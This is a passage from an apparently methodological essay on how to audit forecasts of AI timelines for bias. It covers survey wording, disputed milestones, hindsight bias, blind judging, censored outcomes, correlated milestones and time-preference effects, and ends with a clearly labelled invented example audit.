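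The first figure describes the claims a reader is likely to come across, and the second describes the typical forecaster. An audit of forecasters' bias should use the second and report the first beside it. Otherwise, two forecasters who make many predictions can make the other eight look overoptimistic.

Counting one claim per person raises the problem of which claim to use. Suppose a forecaster predicts human-level AI by 2023, then in 2023 moves the date to 2026, and in 2026 moves it to 2029. His first prediction has failed, but his latest isn't due yet. Using only the latest means an auditor will never record a failure as long as the forecaster keeps revising, while using only the first ignores anything the forecaster has learned since. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few dates in advance, such as the first day of every fifth year, and use the prediction each person held on each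 date.

### What the forecaster committed to

"AI could do most office work by 2027" is compatible with almost any outcome, because even a 5% chance makes it true. An auditor who rewrites "could" or "may" as "will" makes the forecast more confident than it was. Depending on the outcome, she will then either record an optimistic error the forecaster didn't make or credit him with foresight he didn't claim. She should leave such statements out of the main score but report how many there were, since a forecaster who says "could" about everything has avoided being tested. For "likely" or "probably", she can calculate the score at both ends of a range, such as 55% and 90%, and see whether the verdict changes.

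Judging a conditional forecast means deciding whether its condition was met and, if so, whether the predicted event happened. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2040 if funding keeps growing. If funding stops growing, the forecast is void, whatever happens to AI. Whoever decides whether funding kept growing should do so without considering whether the forecast came true. Otherwise the researcher's supporters can excuse a wrong forecast by deciding that funding stopped growing. The auditor also can't treat 80% as the researcher's overall probability. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance that funding will keep growing, and that human-level AI can't arrive by 2040 unless it does, his overall probability is only 40%.

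The forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". A war that stopped research would void those forecasts.

The word "predict" is ambiguous. AI Impacts notes that one person may predict the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another predicts the year when it seems almost certain. They may also have different events in mind. Two AI researchers, Pei Wang and Nils Nilsson, were interviewed about human-level AI. Wang described a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. A database could record both men's dates as predictions of the same event.

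Old forecasts are often vaguer. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy raises the question of whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. He allows an auditor to score a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. The 1964 forecast doesn't meet that standard, because a chess program could be a high-IQ machine on one reading and not on another.

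### How the question changes the date

Surveys avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same definition, but small changes in the question can produce very different dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of two versions of the question. Some gave the number of years until machines would have a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being able to do every task. Others gave the chance that machines could do so within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. The second version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

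If machines reach this level in 2050, the forecasts of researchers who chose years will look ten years too early, and the forecasts of those who chose probabilities will look seven years too late. The wording of the question alone would have reversed the apparent direction of their bias. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare one group's dates with another group's probabilities. To find out whether AGI researchers are more optimistic than other AI researchers, for example, she needs both groups' answers to the same version of the question.

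Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that could do all tasks and 2116 for machines that could do all jobs. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, the dates were 2042 and 2098. A job consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do all jobs as soon as they can do all tasks, but the date for jobs was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey.

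Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for jobs and tasks differed by decades. The questions about jobs came after others about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that assumption seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

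An audit should include both the 2042 and 2098 dates, because someone could quote only the earlier one to show that AI researchers expect human-level AI soon, or only the later one to show that they don't.

### Whether machine translation had reached the milestone

Even a carefully worded forecast can be hard to judge, as one milestone in the 2016 survey shows. It required AI to translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The median forecast was 2023.

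People who graded the survey early that year disagreed about whether AI had met the milestone. One counted it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Another counted it as unmet after asking three bilingual friends, who all thought they were still better than AI at translating web pages. Neither test covered most types of text or most popular languages. Alexander, drawing on three judges, still listed the milestone as unmet in a table published that June.

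A better test would have readers compare human and machine translations across, say, ten languages and five types of text, without knowing which were which. But another ambiguity would remain. If "most types of text and most languages" means most types within most languages, AI could pass by matching people on three types of text in each of six languages, or 18 of the 50 combinations. If it means most of the combinations, AI would need to match people on at least 26.

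The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes forecasts hard to judge. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. When no laboratory has done a task, judges have to guess whether one could have. The forecast that AI would soon beat the best Angry Birds players is the clearest failure in the 2016 survey, but it may have been right about what was feasible if no leading laboratory made a serious attempt.

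If ChatGPT met the translation milestone in late 2022, the event came slightly earlier than the median forecast. If nothing had met it by the end of 2023, it came late. An auditor who can't decide should score the forecast both ways. For a forecast with probability *r*, the two possible Brier scores differ by

|(1 − *r*)² − *r*²| = |1 − 2*r*|.

The dispute over whether the event happened doesn't change the Brier score of a 50% forecast, but a 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't.

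Disputes over whether an event happened affect the measurement of bias differently. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The ruling on each disputed event changes that share by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of events, whatever probability the forecaster gave. With four disputed events out of 32, the measured bias could vary by 12.5 percentage points. If it ranges from 5 points too high to 7.5 points too low, the audit hasn't shown whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall.

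Forecasts of human-level AI may produce the same dispute on a larger scale. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The researchers who said AGI exists would presumably count a prediction of AGI by 2026 as correct.

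### Benchmarks that change

Even forecasts of benchmark scores can be hard to judge, because people sometimes find faults in a test after the forecast is made, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best model will score at least 60% on a set of 100 problems, and the best model solves 57. The test's designers then discover that ten of the problems have wrong answer keys, and that the model was marked wrong on all ten. Without those problems, its score is 57 out of 90, or 63%, and the forecast has come true.

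The main score should be based on the original version because the forecaster based his prediction on earlier results from that version, which contained the same errors. The auditor should add a second score based on the corrected result, especially if she wants to know whether he misjudged the models' abilities.

Scores also depend on how the testers run a model. A model that solves a typical problem 40% of the time on one attempt will solve it 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴) if it has four independent attempts and only needs to succeed once. Access to tools or more computing time can also change the score. If the forecast doesn't specify the conditions, the auditor should use the ones that produced the forecaster's starting score. If nobody can tell what they were, the result is unclear.

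### Hindsight and blind judging

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. A judge who knows how successful chatbots became may decide that a vague remark about "talking machines" obviously referred to them. She may also decide that the prediction was too easy to deserve credit.

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect (r = 0.17). This is equivalent to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between people who know the outcome and people who don't. If their probability estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap is about seven points. Most auditors would want to detect a directional bias of that size, so even a small hindsight effect could matter. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the task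 and what they learned about the outcome. But these studies concerned probability judgements, and hindsight may have more or less influence on how judges interpret an old prediction.

The pattern of results also suggested that hindsight bias comes mainly from how people process information, with motives playing a smaller part. Choosing judges who have no stake in AI therefore won't remove it. Hiding information from them should help more, and an audit could do so as follows:

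1. A collector gathers every prediction that fits the sampling rule, then removes the forecaster's name, the date and the deadline.
2. A second person writes a test for each event without looking up whether it happened. One critic who expects AI soon and another who doesn't check the tests for loopholes.
3. At least three judges work separately. Each receives only the event and its test, and reports the date it first happened, "not yet" or "unclear".
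4. The collector compares the judges' dates with the original deadlines.
5. The auditor publishes every verdict and scores the unclear cases both ways.

If judges are asked for a date without seeing the forecaster's, they don't know which answer would make the forecaster right. A judge who sees "by 2023" can guess that answering 2022 will help the forecaster and answering 2024 will hurt him.

The auditor should also report how often the judges agreed, after allowing for chance. Suppose two judges each mark 80% of events as "not yet" and the rest as having happened. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is

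(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the judges agree on 84% of events, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, which means they achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance.

Blinding will never be complete, because many judges will recognise a famous prediction without its author's name, and anyone who writes a test today already knows a good deal about what AI can do. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on the test when they make the prediction. Muehlhauser warns that the cost of having human judges settle a vague forecast can often be prohibitive.

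### Language models as judges

Language models could reduce the work of judging predictions, but their training data may include the outcomes. This matters most in back-forecasting, where an auditor asks a model what a well-informed person would have predicted in the past, as a baseline for how hard a question was. Suppose she asks for the chance, as of 2016, that AI would write a good school history essay by 2023. A model trained on text about ChatGPT might answer 80%, which would make the experts' 50% look too cautious. She can tell the model to ignore everything after 2016, but it may not do so.

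A safer method is to use a model without web access whose training data ended before the outcome. The auditor can test this by asking the model what happened. A correct and detailed answer is good evidence that the training data included the outcome, but a wrong answer doesn't rule this out. The auditor can also compare the model's forecasts for events just before and just after its training data ended. If its average Brier score is 0.08 for the earlier events and 0.20 for equally difficult later ones, the training data probably included some of the earlier outcomes.

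A model that writes the tests for settling predictions shouldn't have information about the outcomes either. A model that applies those tests needs evidence about what happened, but it may recognise a well-known forecaster from his phrasing or draw on somebody else's grading of his record. To check for this, the auditor can reword a sample of the predictions, attach different names to them and see whether the verdicts change. She should also have people judge some of the same predictions, because several copies of one model can make the same mistake.

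## Statistical controls for an audit of AI timelines

Once judges have ruled on AI predictions, the auditor has to work out what the rulings show about bias. Few long-range forecasts are old enough to have an outcome, which Sarma and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Those that do are an unrepresentative sample, because whether the auditor can settle a forecast depends on when the event happened and which date the forecaster named, and both affect the error she is trying to measure.

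### Events that have not happened yet

Suppose forecasters expect four AI milestones in year 10, and the milestones arrive in years 4, 8, 12 and 16. An auditor in year 10 who counts only the milestones that have arrived sees the first two. The forecasts for them were six years and two years too late, so she concludes that forecasters expect progress too late. The other two forecasts will turn out to be two years and six years too early, so the average error across all four is zero.

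Suppose four milestones are forecast for years 4, 8, 12 and 16, and all four arrive in year 10. The average error is zero. But an auditor in year 9 who counts only passed deadlines sees two failures and concludes that forecasters expect progress too early. Statisticians call the missing arrival dates censored, because the auditor knows only that the milestones hadn't arrived by year 9.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the first kind of error in data from Metaculus. By August 2024 the site had settled 2,018 yes/no questions, including 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 events had happened, because a question could not be settled as "no" before its deadline. These questions were only 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the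 share of events that happened, for a given forecast probability, by 1.47 percentage points.

The same mistake can reveal the answers in tests of language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose questions all had answers by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled it so soon, so a model could infer the answer from the date of the test. At least 3.8% of the questions in that test had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

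Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the auditor could have verified every possible answer by the audit date, as does Lehmann. This filter works well when everyone has answered the same questions, but not when people have chosen their own dates. In 2026 it would keep a prediction of human-level AI by 2025 and drop a prediction of it by 2060.

### Scoring "not yet"

To keep both people in the sample, the auditor can check what probability each forecaster gave to a milestone arriving by a date that has already passed. Suppose each forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time up to twice the year they named. In the example where everyone named year 10, they gave each milestone a 25% chance of arriving by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10. One of the four milestones had arrived by year 5 and two by year 10, so the forecasts show no bias.

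This works less well when all the milestones arrive in year 10. The four forecasts give an average chance of 55% by year 9, when no milestone has arrived, and 62% by year 11, when all of them have. Scoring all four still gives a smaller error in year 9 than scoring only the two whose dates had passed, which give an average of 78%. But milestones that arrive together provide little more evidence than one milestone, whichever scoring method is used.

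*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) applied fixed-date scoring to the 32 milestones in Grace's survey, using the chance researchers had given each milestone of arriving within five and a half years. Together, these forecasts implied about nine arrivals, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15, so the average forecast could have been anywhere from 6 percentage points too high to 19 points too low.

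Alexander's count of six early milestones and six late ones also suggested little bias, but the balance depended partly on when he counted. He included early arrivals whatever their forecast dates, but included unmet milestones only after their dates had passed.

Levermore also tested whether different dates would have scored better. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Multiplying every expected wait by 1.2 worsened it to 0.25, and dividing by 1.2 worsened it to 0.21. A factor of 1.5 in either direction gave 0.26 or 0.27. If the researchers had consistently expected milestones too early, longer waits should have improved the score. The test is rough because Levermore usually rounded each probability down to the nearest one in the survey, so a small change in a date could move a forecast from 10% to 50%.

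An auditor with full forecasts can use every date instead of one. Let *F*(*s*) be the stated chance that an event happens by time *s*, and let τ be the audit date. The score is

∫₀^τ [*F*(*s*) − *A*(*s*)]² d*s*,

where *A*(*s*) is 1 if the event had happened by time *s* and 0 if not. This adds up the Brier scores for all dates until the audit. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that it gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs about that period.

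A survival likelihood also scores forecasts whether or not the event has happened, but on a logarithmic scale. If the event happened at time *t*, the forecast scores −ln *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) is the probability density it gave to that time. If the event hasn't happened by time τ, the forecast scores −ln[1 − *F*(τ)], which is lower, and therefore better, the more probability it gave to the event not happening by τ.

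Suppose Iris gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived, and Jonas gives it 5%. Each forecast is scored by the negative natural log of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the milestone is still missing after eight years, an outcome to which Iris gave a 43% chance and Jonas 66%, they score 0.84 and 0.41. If it arrives in the eighth year, to which Iris gave a 4.8% chance and Jonas 3.5%, they score 3.04 and 3.35. An audit that scored only arrivals would leave out the cases that favour Jonas, in which the milestone is still missing.

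Auditing only the AI milestones that have arrived would favour people who expect AI too early. Taggart and colleagues showed a similar effect with simulated failures of 10,000 products. One forecaster knew the correct odds, while a second had the same information but expected failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the second forecaster had the better average score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). When the researchers scored all the products over the first six months, the first forecaster did better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

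It has been proved that, under general conditions, no score can fairly rank forecasts of an event's average arrival date when some dates are censored. Medians don't have this problem, so an auditor should record the date by which each forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

All these methods require an audit date chosen independently of when the events happen. An auditor who starts work because of a famous breakthrough violates this requirement, because she has chosen a date just after an event. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, state a similar condition for data in which the cut-off varies from case to case. They also warn against using the forecast under evaluation to adjust for missing outcomes. In their experiments, scores adjusted this way sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the correct one.

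Some outcomes are missing only because nobody has resolved the questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* mentions a question writer who planned to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions within weeks and had not done so 18 months later. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), 69 of 111 AI questions on Metaculus had clear outcomes by June 2023. Two years earlier, an analysis of 64 resolved questions had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

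An auditor should settle overdue questions herself or show how much they could change the result. Suppose 60 questions are due, 40 have rulings and 16 of those are "yes". The share of events that happened could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on the other 20.

### Milestones that share one trend

AI milestones tend to arrive early together or late together, because better chips and training methods help with many tasks at once. If each of *n* forecast errors has variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

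σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

Independent errors would give σ²/*n*. The *n* questions therefore carry the weight of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 30/15.5, or about two. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is exactly two.

If every forecast is 50%, the average difference between forecast and outcome over 30 independent questions has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 36 points, and even a large bias would be impossible to detect. At a correlation of 0.1, the 30 questions provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The auditor's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the correlation, which she may not know.

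Scoring questions that depend on one another also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks the winner of an American presidential election and answers every question about US politics as if that guess were certain. Suppose 30 AI questions all depend on whether one training method keeps working, which has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. If ten others answer 100% to every question and another ten answer 0%, ten people will finish with perfect scores whatever happens. A ranking would put them first and might make their side of the debate look well informed.

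Resampling lets the auditor estimate her uncertainty without assuming a correlation. To resample by question, she draws 30 questions at random from the 30 in the audit, allowing repeats, and calculates the average lean. She does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. All the forecasts on a question stay together, so 500 people's answers to one question don't count as 500 outcomes.

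To resample by period, she draws whole years, or groups of years, instead of single questions. Suppose the 30 questions fall into five periods of six. All the milestones in three of the periods arrive, and none of those in the other two do. Forecasts of 50% on every question would be 10 points too low on average, because 60% of the milestones arrive. Resampling by question gives a standard error of 9 points, and resampling by period gives 22. The larger figure is more realistic because the milestones within each period have the same outcome.

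Five periods are too few for a precise range, and resampling can't reveal a surprise that affected all of them. If AI progressed faster than anyone could reasonably have expected throughout the record, the forecasts will look too low in every resample.

### Simple rules and equal information

Comparing forecasters with a simple rule that extends recent trends can help to identify unexpectedly fast progress. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen by 10 points a year to 40%, so the rule predicts 60% in two years. If its past errors over two years had a standard deviation of 10 points, the rule implies a 16% chance of a score of at least 70%. A forecaster puts that chance at 20%, and the score reaches 75%. Her probability was low, but the rule's was even lower, and wishful thinking cannot affect the rule. If this happened on many questions, unexpectedly fast progress would explain her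 errors at least as well as a desire for AI to be slow.

A no-change rule can give an unmet milestone a small chance of being reached, based on how often similar milestones arrived in the past. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either kind of rule across all the settled questions. An auditor should calculate both rules' predictions using only data available at the time of the forecasts, and should remember that the rules can be biased too.

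A third comparison tests whether forecasters could tell which milestones would come first. In Levermore's data, someone who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would arrive, but not which ones, would have scored 0.215. The researchers scored 0.19, only a little better. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of the order.

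When an audit compares people on the same questions, they should also have had the same information. Forecasts made in May and July 2022 of the 2024 record on the MATH benchmark have similar horizons but rest on very different evidence, because Minerva's result came out between them. Matching the dates of forecasts also matches their horizons when the question is the same, but when the questions differ the auditor has to match both, because a two-year forecast made in 2016 may have been much easier or harder than one made in 2022.

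Information dates are especially unreliable for language models. Paleka and colleagues found signs that a version of GPT-4o had information about a meeting held after its official training cutoff. Limiting a web search by date doesn't solve the problem. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the pandemic began. Paleka and colleagues suggest treating a model's release date as the latest possible date of its knowledge.

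### Revised forecasts and early rewards

Choosing a few scoring dates in advance, as for people who keep moving their predicted dates, also works for forecasters who revise their probabilities until a question closes. Averaging their daily scores instead can be unfair if the question may close early. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance of announcing a result on the first day of a 100-day question and no chance afterwards. If the announcement comes, the question closes and the first day's forecast determines the whole score. Otherwise that forecast counts for only a hundredth of it. A forecaster who reports *r* on the first day and 0% afterwards has an expected Brier score of

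0.01(1 − *r*)² + 0.99*r*²/100,

which is lowest when *r* is about 50%. She should say 50% when she believes 1%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms (2021)* describes a similar incentive on real platforms, though it suggests that forecasters don't exploit it consciously. Giving the first day a weight of one hundredth in both cases removes the incentive.

Impatience can have a similar effect even under a proper score. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030, a "yes" may earn its reward next month, but a "no" has to wait until 2030. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that a forecaster who prefers early rewards should report too high a probability. Let *p* be the true chance of the event, *e* the chance that it happens early, and *k* the extra value she puts on an early reward. Under the Brier score, her best report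 is

(*p* + *ek*)/(1 + *ek*).

A forecaster's best answer can differ from her true belief if she is paid under a proper scoring rule as soon as a question resolves. For example, she may think an AI milestone has a 50% chance of being reached by the deadline, including a 20% chance of being reached early. If she values early rewards 50% more, she maximizes her expected reward by reporting about 55%. An auditor might mistake this for wishful thinking about AI.

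Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect in forecasts by 202 Metaculus users. They compared forecasts of events with a scheduled date, such as elections, to forecasts of events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When events happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% for scheduled events and 36.4% for the others. When events happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%.

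Questions about events with and without a scheduled date covered different topics and could have attracted different people, so the researchers added controls one at a time. They measured how much lower the calibration line's slope was for events with no scheduled date. A larger gap meant that high probabilities were more inflated for those events. The gap was 0.095 with all forecasts pooled, 0.131 when they compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds of event, and 0.129 after they also balanced the topics. Using only one forecast per person on each event changed the gap little.

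These results don't prove that impatience was the cause, since some other error could affect events without a scheduled date. But in a small set of questions about whether something would not happen, forecasts tended to be too low, as the theory predicts. Half the forecasts covered periods shorter than 118 days, and Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect over longer ones. They suggest that the effect may partly explain over-optimistic forecasts of new technology.

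### Separating preference from knowledge

To test for wishful thinking, the auditor needs to establish what each forecaster wanted, using evidence that predates the forecast, such as a public campaign or a shareholding. Otherwise she might infer from someone's prediction of early AI that he wants it early, and then report that his wishes match his forecasts. She should also record separately what people want, what they have publicly defended and what they would gain from, because a researcher can dread an outcome that would prove her public position right.

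The most useful comparison is between people with opposed preferences who answer the same questions. Suppose a hopeful camp wants a set of milestones to arrive, and its forecasts average *f*. A wary camp wants them not to arrive, and its forecasts average *s*. If a share *x* of the milestones arrives, the hopeful camp leans toward its favoured answer by *f* − *x* and the wary camp leans toward its own by *x* − *s*. The average of the two is

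(*f* − *s*)/2.

The outcome *x* cancels out of the camps' average lean toward their favoured answers, so an auditor can calculate that average before the outcome is known. But she can't tell how much of the lean comes from each camp. For Ben's 60% and Ana's 30% on fusion, the average is 15 points. The whole error is Ben's if the true chance is 30%, Ana's if it is 60%, and shared equally if it is 45%. An auditor can distinguish these cases only with the outcomes of many questions. The next group of questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes due in 2030.

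Differences in knowledge also contribute to the gap between camps. The auditor should compare people with similar expertise and similar access to unreleased models, but Krizan and Windschitl point out that matching the amount people know isn't enough. Two researchers may each have read 50 papers, but one may have read mostly about successes and the other mostly about failures. Asking forecasters which recent results they knew about would help, as would giving everyone the same evidence before they answer.

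Some disagreement will remain after these controls. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Wishes might explain that, but so might different views about which past technologies AI resembles. A campaigner may also state a high probability because she considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

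People can also join an AI company because they already expect human-level AI soon. Forecasts they made before joining can help show whether the belief or the job came first. Suppose two engineers both give a milestone a 40% chance, and then a company offers each of them a job. One accepts and later says 55%, while the other declines and later says 50%. The five-point difference between them is a better estimate of the job's effect than the first engineer's full 15-point rise. But the job may have changed what she knew as well as what she wanted, or she may have accepted it because she was already becoming more optimistic.

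Comparing forecasts by the same person avoids some of these problems. A researcher may want AI to discover drugs and not want it to break into computers. If her probabilities are too high for the first kind of milestone and too low for the second, general optimism about AI can't explain both errors. The BIN model would count such errors as noise. She may still know more about one subject than the other, so the auditor should check whether the errors reverse among people with the opposite wishes.

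### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor examines forecasts of whether 40 AI milestones would arrive within six years, and 16 of them did. Before forecasting, members of a hopeful camp had publicly welcomed faster AI progress, and members of a wary camp had campaigned to slow it. The table shows how many percentage points each camp's average forecast was above or below the share of milestones that arrived. Each row keeps the controls in the rows above it, except for the first row's restriction to the 16 milestones that arrived.

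| Control added | Hopeful camp | Wary camp | Half the gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (arrivals only) | −30 | −50 | 10 |
| All 40 milestones, scored at six years | +18 | −6 | 12 |
| One forecast per person | +14 | −6 | 10 |
| Same information date | +10 | −6 | 8 |
| Similar expertise and access | +7 | −3 | 5 |
| Subtracting the trend rule's error | +2 | −8 | 5 |

In the first row, both camps seem to have expected too little progress. Including the 24 missing milestones reverses the result for the hopeful camp, which then seems to have expected too much. That lean falls by four points when the auditor stops counting every revision, because a few enthusiasts revised their forecasts every week. It falls by another four when she matches information dates, because many hopeful forecasters answered after the release of an impressive new model.

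Matching for expertise and access moves both camps' forecasts closer to the outcome. The trend rule gave the milestones an average chance of 45%, which was five points too high. Measured against that rule, the wary camp looks more biased than the hopeful one. The choice of baseline affects which camp looks more biased, but it does not change the gap between them.

The estimate of the remaining five points in the last column is fairly precise. If the matched sample has 25 people in each camp, and people's average forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% range for these 40 questions is about 1 to 9 points. That range allows for chance differences between people, but not for differences in knowledge that the auditor failed to record.

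Each camp's own lean is far less certain than the gap between the camps, because it depends on the outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 milestones are equivalent to only 1.95 independent ones, and each camp's lean has a standard error of about 35 points. The audit therefore gives some evidence that preferences pushed the camps apart, but almost none about which camp was closer to the truth. Adding another 40 milestones from the same six years would raise the equivalent number of independent milestones only from 1.95 to 1.98.
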